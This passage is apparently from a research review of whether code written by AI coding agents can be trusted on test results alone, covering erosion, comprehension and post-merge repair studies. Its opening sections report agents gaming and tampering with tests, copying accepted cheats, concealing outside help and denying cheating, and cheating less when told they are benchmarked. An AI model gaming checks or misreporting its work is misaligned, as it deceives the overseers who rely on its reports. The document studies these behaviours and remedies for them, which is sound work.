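| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The choice of model matters, even among models from the same company. Small differences near the top of the table mean less, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

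Teams shouldn't expect these same percentages in daily work. A test for cheating has to give the agent a chance to cheat, and many ordinary tasks offer no tempting shortcut, so everyday rates could be lower. They could also be higher if models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative. The choice of scenarios evidently also has a large effect on the rate, since the same post reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's.

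User reports can't show how often agents tamper with tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 complaints about agents. A classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The site describes the complaints as unverified reports, and nobody knows how many runs had no such problems.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied 20,111 agents, built on six frontier models, under conditions close to test-only review. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

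Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. In trials that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Earlier exposure also affected new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. A software factory whose agents build on each other's attempts may therefore need to hide rejected work from them.

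Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Some of what researchers count as cheating may come from models misreading their instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra to show its own ability at chess. The model used outside help in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used none in five runs. Five runs are few, but the result suggests that a clearer specification can prevent some apparent cheating as well as honest mistakes. The result doesn't explain why the model left the help out of its final answer.

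### Evidence on the remedies

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that strict instructions lowered the cheating rate on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%.

A team can prevent an agent from changing the tests used to judge its work, but the best evidence that this helps is indirect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 older models took shortcuts in multi-step tasks, including interfering with the evaluation and skipping verification steps. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Closing off shortcuts in the environment reduced the rates, but because the benchmark counted several kinds of shortcut, this result doesn't isolate the effect of locking test files.

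Locking the tests completely would also get in the way of ordinary work. If the shop raises the discount threshold to $150, the correct total for an order with $120 of goods changes from $116 back to $128, and somebody has to update the test. In the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, 69% of the test files that agents touched were existing files they had modified. A workable compromise is to let the agent propose such edits and have a person approve them. That requires some reading, but often only of a few expected values. People would also then be reviewing the kind of change that projects in Agarwal and colleagues' study were most likely to merge without review.

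If the tests exist before the code, the agent can't fit them to whatever it wrote. A person can also check the expected results while they are still a short list. But agents can still cheat when the tests are fixed early. A third of the agents in Vaid's experiment cheated in the first round, even though they were working toward tests they had been given. Writing the tests first also doesn't correct a misreading if the same agent writes both the tests and the code. An agent that thinks gift cards are goods will expect $90 whether it writes the test before or after the code. Neither the experiment nor this example shows how much early tests help. That would take a comparison of the same agents with tests written before and after the code.

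Researchers have studied held-out tests mainly as a way to detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, then compared three detectors: held-out tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added very little.

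Failing a held-out test is poor evidence of cheating, because a program written without cheating can also fail one through ordinary bugs. That limitation matters less to a team that only wants to keep bad code out, since it can reject any program that fails, whether or not cheating was involved. METR's study, in which maintainers rejected many PRs that had passed hidden tests, gives a better idea of how much bad code gets through.

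Held-out tests can also become less useful with repeated use. StrongDM's agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass, and they can learn a little about the scenarios from each reported failure. After enough rounds, an agent could write code that passes the scenarios but doesn't do what the user needs. A team can limit this by keeping back a second set of scenarios and running it only once, before release. If the agents writing the code and the tests misread the requirements in the same way, hiding the tests won't expose the mistake unless the expected results come from another source.

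**Using a different model to write the tests** is meant to lower the share of errors that the tests repeat. The benefit depends on whether different models make different mistakes. Snorkel AI's July results allow a rough check. Three models each solved about a third of what must have been 95 tasks. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on about 26 tasks, but they all failed on 40.

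Some of that overlap must come from tasks that are hard for any model, and the benchmark scored solutions rather than tests. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a second model's errors are independent of the first's. A more direct experiment would be to give one model specifications that another had misread and count how often the tests it wrote exposed the mistake. Even a tester with entirely independent errors can't supply requirements that the specification leaves out.

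## Whether unread code becomes harder to change and understand

Even honest, well-designed tests only show that a program works today. Next month an agent will have to add to the same code, and under test-only review nobody will know what state the code is in. The shop's duplicated discount rule, for instance, may have a third copy by then. Supporters of the practice can reply that agents will do the later work too, so bad structure matters to people only if it slows or stops the agents.

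### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks set one task and score the result, so a poor design has no later consequences. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in all. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the program it has written so far, without the earlier conversation, and has to add the new feature.

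In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add searches for structural patterns and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has to rewrite much of it for the second and again for the fifth. The specifications describe only the program's inputs and expected outputs, so the agent chooses the structure itself.

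The agents never see the tests or the results. Tests from earlier checkpoints continue to apply, so a fault from the second checkpoint can count against every later one. This is harsher than test-only review, in which the agent or the developer would see a failure and repair it. The benchmark's pass rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a team with a good test suite would do. Its measurements of code structure are more relevant, because seeing test results would give a team no reason to tidy code that works.

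### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. They call the first structural erosion, which happens when an agent keeps adding logic to functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" adds about 1 more. The researchers then give each function a mass:

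mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose the shop's program has three functions. The agent then adds gift cards, foreign shipping and members' prices, and puts all six new decisions into the checkout function.

| Function | Complexity and lines before | Mass before | Complexity and lines after | Mass after |
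|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout total | 8, 36 lines | 8 × 6 = 48 | 14, 64 lines | 14 × 8 = 112 |
| Refund | 5, 25 lines | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5, 25 lines | 25 |
| Invoice | 3, 16 lines | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3, 16 lines | 12 |
| **All three** | | 85 | | 149 |

Before the change, no function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0%. Afterward, erosion is 112 ÷ 149, or 75%. If the agent had put the new decisions into separate small functions, erosion would still be 0%.

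Because the cutoff at 10 is abrupt, one extra "if" can greatly change the score of a small program, though it would barely change the score of a program with hundreds of functions. If the 64-line checkout function had a complexity of exactly 10, erosion would be 0%. At 11, it would be 88 ÷ 125, or 70%.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. If 15 of every 100 lines are duplicates and 10 match a pattern, including 5 that are also duplicates, verbosity is 20%. A copied discount rule would raise verbosity but might not affect erosion.

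### What happened as the programs grew

The researchers tested 15 models without giving them any instructions about quality. Over the course of a problem, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had written a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, though one small helper function could have handled them all.

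Nearly all of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%. The density of other wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%. So the agents repeated more code as they went on, but otherwise wrote much the same sort of code throughout.

Human-written code also degrades over time, so the researchers took the same measurements in 473 public Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The table compares these with some of the agents' results. Its last column shows the share of checkpoints at which the program passed every test, old and new.

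| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 34% | 19% | |
| Average of all agents | 68% | 44% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 51% | 33% | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.4, told to avoid bad patterns | 28% | 24% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5, told to avoid bad patterns | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |

The agents' code was on average 2.0 times as eroded as the human code and 2.3 times as verbose. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human repositories, but the agents' code eroded about five times as fast per step. The per-step comparison is shaky because each of the agents' checkpoints adds a feature, while the gap between two sampled human commits could be a one-line fix or months of work.

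GPT 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 14.8%, and no agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. The rate makes performance look worse than it was because faults from earlier checkpoints count again at later ones. GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and the tests of each feature's core behavior at 66.8%.

In two of the rows, the prompt listed bad patterns for the agent to avoid. GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half, to well below the average for human repositories, but its code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Across the models and prompts, quality declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that pace, a program that started at 20% would reach 30% after about eight more features. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last when the prompt listed bad patterns. A prompt that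 made agents plan before coding also lowered both measures, but by less.

None of these runs included a clean-up step, and an instruction at the start is a weaker remedy than the OpenAI team's automated clean-ups. SlopCodeBench therefore tests agents left to work on their own, and its results don't show that erosion is inevitable in a software factory that regularly repairs its code.

The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer ones since. Erosion fell from 73% with GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT 5.5, but rose from 70% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7. McCarthy's claim that newer models correct more than they spoil therefore fits the OpenAI models better than the Anthropic ones, at least for code structure.

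### Whether erosion makes later work more expensive

For a team that never reads its code, erosion and verbosity matter only if they make changes slower, more expensive or more likely to fail. There is some evidence that bad structure does this for human maintainers. In the two experiments that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, for example, work on the worse-structured system took about a third longer. Agents may have different difficulties. A 240-line function is tiring for a person to read but fits easily into a model's context window. Duplicated code in a file they never open could mislead either a person or an agent.

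The benchmark's own runs are consistent with erosion making code harder to change, but they don't establish it. Between the start and end of a problem, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold, and the share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. But by the end the program was also larger, the features may have been harder, and an agent that crashed partway scored zero on everything after that. Any of these could produce the same pattern without erosion.

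If erosion was holding the agents back, cleaner code should have helped them at later checkpoints in the prompt experiment. GPT 5.5's code became much cleaner, yet it passed fewer checkpoints (about 18 of 196, down from 29) and each checkpoint cost 11% more. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.3 Codex didn't pass more checkpoints with cleaner code either. These results count against the idea that erosion was the agents' main problem, at least over eight checkpoints or fewer, but they aren't conclusive. A warning against over-engineering may also lead an agent to leave out checks that the hidden tests require, and good structure may take dozens of changes before it saves more effort than it took.

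A better experiment would start with two versions of one program that pass the same tests, one tidy and one eroded, and have the same agent add the same ten features to each. Any difference in the cost of running the agent or in the number of broken tests would come from the code's structure.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Longer-term evidence comes from real projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects before and after their developers adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and compared the changes with those in projects that did not adopt it. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups. If complexity rose by 15% in the adopting projects and by 5% in the others, the method would attribute ten percentage points of the increase to Cursor.

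Development sped up temporarily after projects adopted Cursor, but the increases in code complexity and in warnings from automatic code checkers lasted. Faster project growth accounted for part of these increases. After allowing for growth, He and colleagues still found complexity 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor, but they found no separate effect on warnings.

The researchers also estimated that doubling a project's complexity reduced the number of lines it later added by 64.5%, and that doubling its warnings reduced the number by 50.3%. By these estimates, complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the speed gained from adopting Cursor. The 9% rise is far smaller, so Cursor's direct effect on complexity looks modest, and the greater danger is how fast the codebase grows.

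This is the best evidence here that measured complexity is associated with slower work, but people were still involved in that work. Lines added are also a crude measure of progress, since a developer who replaces three copies of a discount rule with one improves the program by removing lines. Cursor can suggest a few words, answer questions or act as an agent, so we can't tell from its adoption whether anyone stopped reading diffs.

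### Developers who inherit code written with AI

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested maintainability more directly by having different people extend the code. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web application, 39 with AI help and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new people each extended one of these programs, assigned at random, without any AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers.

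| Second phase | Code written with AI help | Code written without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth afterward (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Plausible differences in time ranged from 90 minutes faster with the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment could have missed a slowdown of about a fifth. The results do make a disastrous effect unlikely for code of this kind. CodeHealth is a commercial score that penalizes more than 25 kinds of structural problem, and Borg works for CodeScene, the company that makes it.

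The one hint of erosion was that the second developer made an already complex function more complex in 55% of the AI-assisted programs, compared with 31% of the others. The search function, which everyone had to change, often had more branches after the first phase, and the second developer then added another. But the second developers also removed complex functions more often from the AI-assisted programs.

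Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Most first-phase participants who had AI help used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and none handed an agent the whole task, so they presumably knew their own code fairly well. Their programs also went through only one further change, whereas SlopCodeBench shows a decline over several. The result is encouraging for AI-assisted code that a professional has worked on, but it is only limited evidence about code that nobody has read.

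Two participants left most of the work to the AI, which is closer to today's practice. Their programs had the two highest CodeHealth scores of the first phase, 9.12 and 8.88. But these participants also added 3,094 and 10,788 lines, including tests, comments and a large styling library, while the median among AI users was 123. A high average score per line does not make it easy for a maintainer to find one rule among ten thousand lines.

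### Edits that the task didn't need

Extra code that does nothing useful is also a problem. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful agent runs by 18 models, including some newer than those in SlopCodeBench, such as GPT-6 Astra. They split each change into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

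Suppose an agent fixes the "100 or more" comparison in the discount rule and also makes the checkout ignore errors from the payment service. Undoing the first edit makes a test fail, so that edit was needed for the task. The second counts as unneeded because no test fails when it is undone.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' changes were 2.33 times as long as the developers', but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. In the code itself, an average of 11% of the agents' blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, both figures were around 20%.

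This favorable comparison uses the tests to determine what is necessary, and the tests miss a lot. When the researchers also ran the code on extra inputs and compared its behavior with that of the developers' fix, the agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than the developers to 4.5 points worse. This stricter check treats the developers' fix as correct, which probably favors the developers. Agents and developers therefore seem fairly close, and which group does better depends on the check used.

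Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers probed this way, 89% changed what the program does on some input, for instance by hiding an error that it used to report. A developer who reads the diff can question such a change, but test results alone won't reveal it, because a block counts as unneeded only if the tests pass with or without it.

Agents can remove some of this surplus themselves. One method undid each block of code if both the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed after all, and about one change in nine stopped solving its task. Asking the agent to check its own diff was safer but found only 36% of the unneeded code.

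The agents' extra tests caught 68% of planted faults, while the projects' existing tests for the same files caught 46%. Later changes to that code are therefore somewhat safer, even if nobody reads it. All three researchers work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes the agent they studied. They looked at single changes, so their results don't conflict with SlopCodeBench's. An agent can add very little unnecessary code in each change and still keep adding to the same overgrown function.

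### How well developers know code they didn't write

The state of the code matters more to people once an agent fails to fix something and a developer has to take over. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much people understand when that happens. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one small Java function by hand, built another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three functions and asked the participants to find them.

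| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Built with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

For functions this small, using the chatbot was worthwhile. It saved about ten minutes of programming, but added 30 seconds of searching and led to some missed faults. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

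Someone who lets an agent write the code without opening the file is probably closer to the third row than to the second, because a chatbot user still has to copy the answer, fit it into the program and run it. The participants also searched for faults soon after writing the code, while they still remembered much of it. They said they had found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original. After six months, that advantage would surely be smaller, and so would the differences between the rows.

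In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half worked with an agent that edited the code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code without looking at it, and added three features with only the chatbot to help.

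The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately than the chatbot users, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers conventionally call large. The two groups did about equally well at adding features. The agent users began with better programs but knew them less well. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot users did better at adding features.

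The agent users' reviewing habits are most relevant to test-only review. The six students who at some point let edits through automatically averaged 61.5% on the questions, while the seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 77.7%. These groups are tiny and may overlap, and the students who reviewed file by file already knew more about web programming. Even these more careful reviewers averaged less than the chatbot group. Reading a diff may therefore give a developer only some of the understanding that comes from writing the code.

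The students used GPT-4.1, an old model, and spent less than an hour on the program. A professional with ten years' experience would know far more about web pages in general, and background knowledge predicted better understanding in both groups. But with the agent, weaker students' programs were as accurate as stronger students', so test results alone would not have shown who understood the code.

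Using an agent also seems to change what people look at. For *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded 11 students in two 20-minute sessions each, one with a chat assistant and one with Cursor's agent. With the chat assistant, the students asked how the code worked and read it to check changes. When they used the agent, they described what the app should do and then looked at the running app, even though nobody had told them to stop reading the code. On students' own projects, those with the agent read code in 29% of their rounds of work, compared with 73% for those with the assistant, according to Pipeline Mag's *The AI Comprehension Gap Tracks Presence, Not Authorship* (2026), an AI-written article about the research. The exact percentages mean little because only five students used the agent on their own project and six used the assistant.

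Schutz and colleagues also recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes. They report that the agent did not reduce mental effort and that the students seemed indifferent to the outcome, even on their own projects. If these findings held up, they would weaken the argument that agents save developers' attention. But the researchers tested few people and inferred motivation from the balance of activity between two electrodes, so the findings at most justify a larger study.

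### Learning, debugging and experienced developers

Understanding a particular program is different from being able to understand programs in general. Anthropic's researchers Shen and Tamkin tested the general skill in a 2026 trial with 52 engineers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Pipeline Mag reports that those who had AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand, and were not significantly faster. The largest difference was on debugging questions. Oertel and colleagues add that participants who had the AI write their code did especially badly.

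People who review code only by its tests still need to be able to debug it. The trial is therefore a serious warning for junior engineers who have never worked any other way. It is much weaker evidence about someone as experienced as Willison. His skills could fade through lack of use, but a short trial of people learning something new cannot show that. Testing it would require following experienced developers for a year or more after they stop reading code.

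*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large British and American companies. The leaders estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. They also said that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the engineers fully understand it, and 79% of the leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

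Undo, the company behind the survey, sells debugging tools, so it gains if managers believe that debugging is the new bottleneck. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), but the results still rely on managers' estimates, and few managers know how many hours their engineers spend debugging. The companies also all have complex, critical systems, which presumably took a lot of debugging before AI. Without a figure from that time, the 16.9 hours cannot show that AI increased debugging time. The survey also does not show that teams debug longer when they understand less of their code. And "fully understand" is a demanding standard that plenty of human-written code would fail too.

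An experienced developer who skips diffs still knows some things that the participants in these experiments didn't. Someone who wrote the shop's specification knows what the discount is for, which customers complain about it and roughly how the checkout should work. This helps them recognize a wrong total, but helps less with finding which of three copies of the discount rule produced it.

People can also learn code when they need it. Participants in the Rostock experiment took about four minutes to find two-thirds of the faults in a function they had never seen. But one person would need roughly ten working weeks to read a codebase the size of the one HumanLayer abandoned, at the pace of Basili and Selby's professionals. A developer can find a fault without reading the whole program, but may not know where to start if they have read none of it.

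## What happens to agent code after it is merged

A team that has merged a bad change can revert it, which restores the old code, or repair it with a follow-up fix. Researchers can count reverts and fixes in a project's public history. Two 2026 studies did this for PRs from the same five agents, using AIDev, the public collection of agent PRs. They seem to disagree about whether agents' code causes more trouble than people's.

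### Reverts within 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged PRs for 90 days each. Within that time, projects reverted 11.5% of the human PRs, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

Kraishan looked for reverts by checking later commits to the file each PR had changed most and flagging those whose messages read like reverts. As described, the method does not check which change the revert undid. If five PRs mainly change the same file and the team then reverts one of them, all five could count as reverted. That may be why the human revert rate is as high as 11.5%. The method also misses faulty code that someone rewrote without describing the change as a revert.

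Kraishan also measured follow-up work, as the number of later commits to the same file per 100 lines in the original PR. By this measure, no agent's code needed more follow-up work than human code, and Claude Code's needed far less, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3. That gap comes mostly from dividing by PR size, because the raw commit counts for Claude Code and human PRs barely differed. The median human PR changed 52 lines and the median Claude Code PR changed 495, so three later commits would give the human PR a score of 5.8 and the Claude Code PR a score of 0.6.

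### Follow-up fixes within 30 days

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for possible repairs to merged agent PRs. They counted later PRs that AIDev labels as fixes, that the same project merged within 30 days, and that edited at least one of the same files. Of 4,505 merged agent PRs, 22.9% had at least one such follow-up.

The researchers then checked whether each candidate fix repaired something the earlier PR had introduced. Two of them labelled a sample by hand, and a language model judged the rest. In a recheck, 90% of the fixes the model had accepted were genuine. Only 4.5% of the agent PRs had a verified fix, which means about four-fifths of those with a candidate fix had none that was verified. This suggests that sharing a file is weak evidence that one change repairs another, so Kraishan's reverts also call for caution.

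For the comparison with people, the researchers used only PRs from the same period.

| Author | Fixed within 30 days | Not fixed | Odds of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 74 | 1,938 | 74 ÷ 1,938 = 0.0382 |
| Humans | 95 | 3,968 | 95 ÷ 3,968 = 0.0239 |

About 3.68% of agent merges needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of human merges, a difference of about 13 in every 1,000. The odds ratio is about 1.6.

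This simple calculation could be misleading if agents did most of their work in projects where everyone's code needs more fixing. Suppose a busy project fixes 10 of its 100 agent PRs and 2 of its 20 human ones, while a quiet project fixes 1 of 50 and 2 of 100. Agents and humans have the same rate within each project, 10% in the busy one and 2% in the quiet one. When the projects are combined, though, the agents' rate is 7.3% and the humans' is 3.3%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore compared agents with humans within each of 218 projects and combined the results. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39, so the odds that an agent's PR needs fixing could be slightly higher than a human's or more than double.

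The agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the pull requests for verified fixes to agent code, and people opened 27.4%. People opened 89.1% of those for human code. Having the agent write the repair suits test-only review, since the developer doesn't have to. But a pull request opened by an agent doesn't show who noticed the fault. A customer may have complained about a refund, for example, and the developer may have passed the complaint on to the agent.

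### How both results can hold

Reverts and fixes are partly alternatives. If a shop discovers that its discount starts above $100 instead of at $100, it can revert the whole feature or have an agent correct one comparison. A team whose agent can write the correction in minutes has less reason to revert. The two studies' figures for individual agents partly fit this explanation.

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
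|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate, so either column alone is misleading about how its code fared. The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 153 and 63 PRs. Codex also supplied about three-quarters of the agent PRs in Kraishan's revert analysis, so any average across agents mostly reflects Codex.

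The two studies also compare agents' work with different sets of human work. Kraishan's human PRs came from 810 projects that also used agents, but those projects supplied only 9,750 agent PRs. The revert figures cover 23,248 merged agent PRs, so more than half must have come from other projects, some of which may seldom revert anything. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison is stronger on this point because it compares agent and human work within the same projects.

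The researchers, however, searched for fixes among the PRs in AIDev, which contains 932,791 agent PRs but only a sample of 6,618 human ones, about eight per project. They could not find fixes that people made in PRs outside that sample. People write most of the fixes to human code, so the missing PRs hide a larger share of those fixes than of the fixes to agent code. The researchers argue that the comparison is fair because they applied the same rules to both groups, but those rules don't correct for the missing PRs.

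If AIDev contains half of the fixes that people wrote, a rough correction removes most of the difference between agent and human code. People wrote about 27 of every 100 fixes found on agent code and 89 of every 100 found on human code, so another 27 and 89 are missing. Adding them back raises the rate from 3.68% to about 4.7% for agent code and from 2.34% to about 4.4% for human code. Nobody has reported the true proportion of these fixes that AIDev contains, so the odds ratio of 1.62 may be real, but it is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

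Neither study could assign tasks at random. Developers choose which work to give an agent, and they give different agents different work. In a sample of merged PRs from AIDev, new features made up 47.3% of Devin's PRs and 39.5% of people's, while Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together did more bug fixing than people. These differences can affect the comparison between agents and people, because a new refund system has more ways to go wrong than a corrected error message, regardless of who writes it.

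All these PRs date from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers have since moved to much more capable models, and the results can't show whether code from the newer models needs less repair or whether developers now give those models riskier work.

### How long agent code survives

Those task figures describe the sample in *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Rahman and colleagues tested whether agents' code is disposable, meaning that teams merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed each of 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged PRs until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025.

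By then, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed. Within the same projects, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly untouched lines change, was 0.83 for agent code relative to human code. If 100 of every 10,000 untouched human lines change in a given week, about 83 of every 10,000 untouched agent lines do.

These figures give every PR the same weight, however many lines it adds. Suppose one PR adds a 5,000-line price list that the shop replaces a week later, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The replacement changes 83% of the lines but affects only 1% of the PRs. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, a few enormous PRs dominated and the difference between agents and humans was no longer statistically significant. Almost none of their analyses found that agent code changed sooner than human code, which is fairly good evidence against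 the idea that it is disposable.

In the first two weeks, agent and human lines changed at the same rate. The difference appeared later, and it could mean that agent code was sound or that people were working elsewhere. When the researchers compared only code that the same project merged in the same month, the combined ratio for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code was 0.96, though few projects had enough of both kinds of code for a precise estimate.

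Even a clear difference in survival would be weak evidence of a difference in quality. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied 32.5 million lines in 120 projects and found that about a quarter of lines in one sample disappeared with their whole file or in a large deletion. Such removals usually reflect a decision about a feature, not a fault in a line. Survival times also depend on how survival is defined. Half of the lines were gone within 1.3 years if a moved or rewritten line counted as dead, but within 3.0 years if Gurov tracked lines through moves and rewrites.

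Bad code can also survive for a long time. In a survival study, the shop's second copy of the discount rule would count as a success until someone remembered to update it.

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), Pham and Ghaleb tracked whole functions and classes. Later commits removed 7.33% of those that agents added, compared with 4.10% of those that people added. The median time to removal was three days for agents and 34 for people. Pham and Ghaleb counted anything that one commit added and a later one removed, so some of the quick removals could be agents revising their own drafts before a merge, rather than failures after release.

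### How often the later edits repair something

If agent code survived only because its faults took longer to appear, a larger share of its later edits should be fixes than for human code. Rahman and colleagues classified the edits by their commit messages and found that 35.6% of those to agent code were fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code, but the difference was not statistically significant.

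They also found that this kind of sorting easily goes wrong. Their program looked for words such as "auth", a sign of security work. When it also accepted those letters inside longer words, it matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits, and the share of edits to agent code classed as testing or security rose from 3.9% to 29.7%.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to the agent files (181 fixes) and 16.8% of those to the human files (284 fixes). New features accounted for a larger share of the changes to agent files than to human files, perhaps because the first version had left something out.

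Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to the agents' files, while the other study found that agents mostly repair their own work. The results may differ partly because the 83% covers every kind of change, not just repairs, and excludes Codex, whose commits Sawada and colleagues couldn't identify. They also classed a commit as human unless it carried an agent's account name, so some of the 83% may be agent work submitted under a developer's name. The shortage of human PRs in AIDev would inflate the agents' share of repairs in the other study.

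Sawada and colleagues warn that a low rate of change does not prove quality. Developers may avoid files they don't understand, and some files may hardly be used. Both explanations are especially plausible for code that nobody has read.

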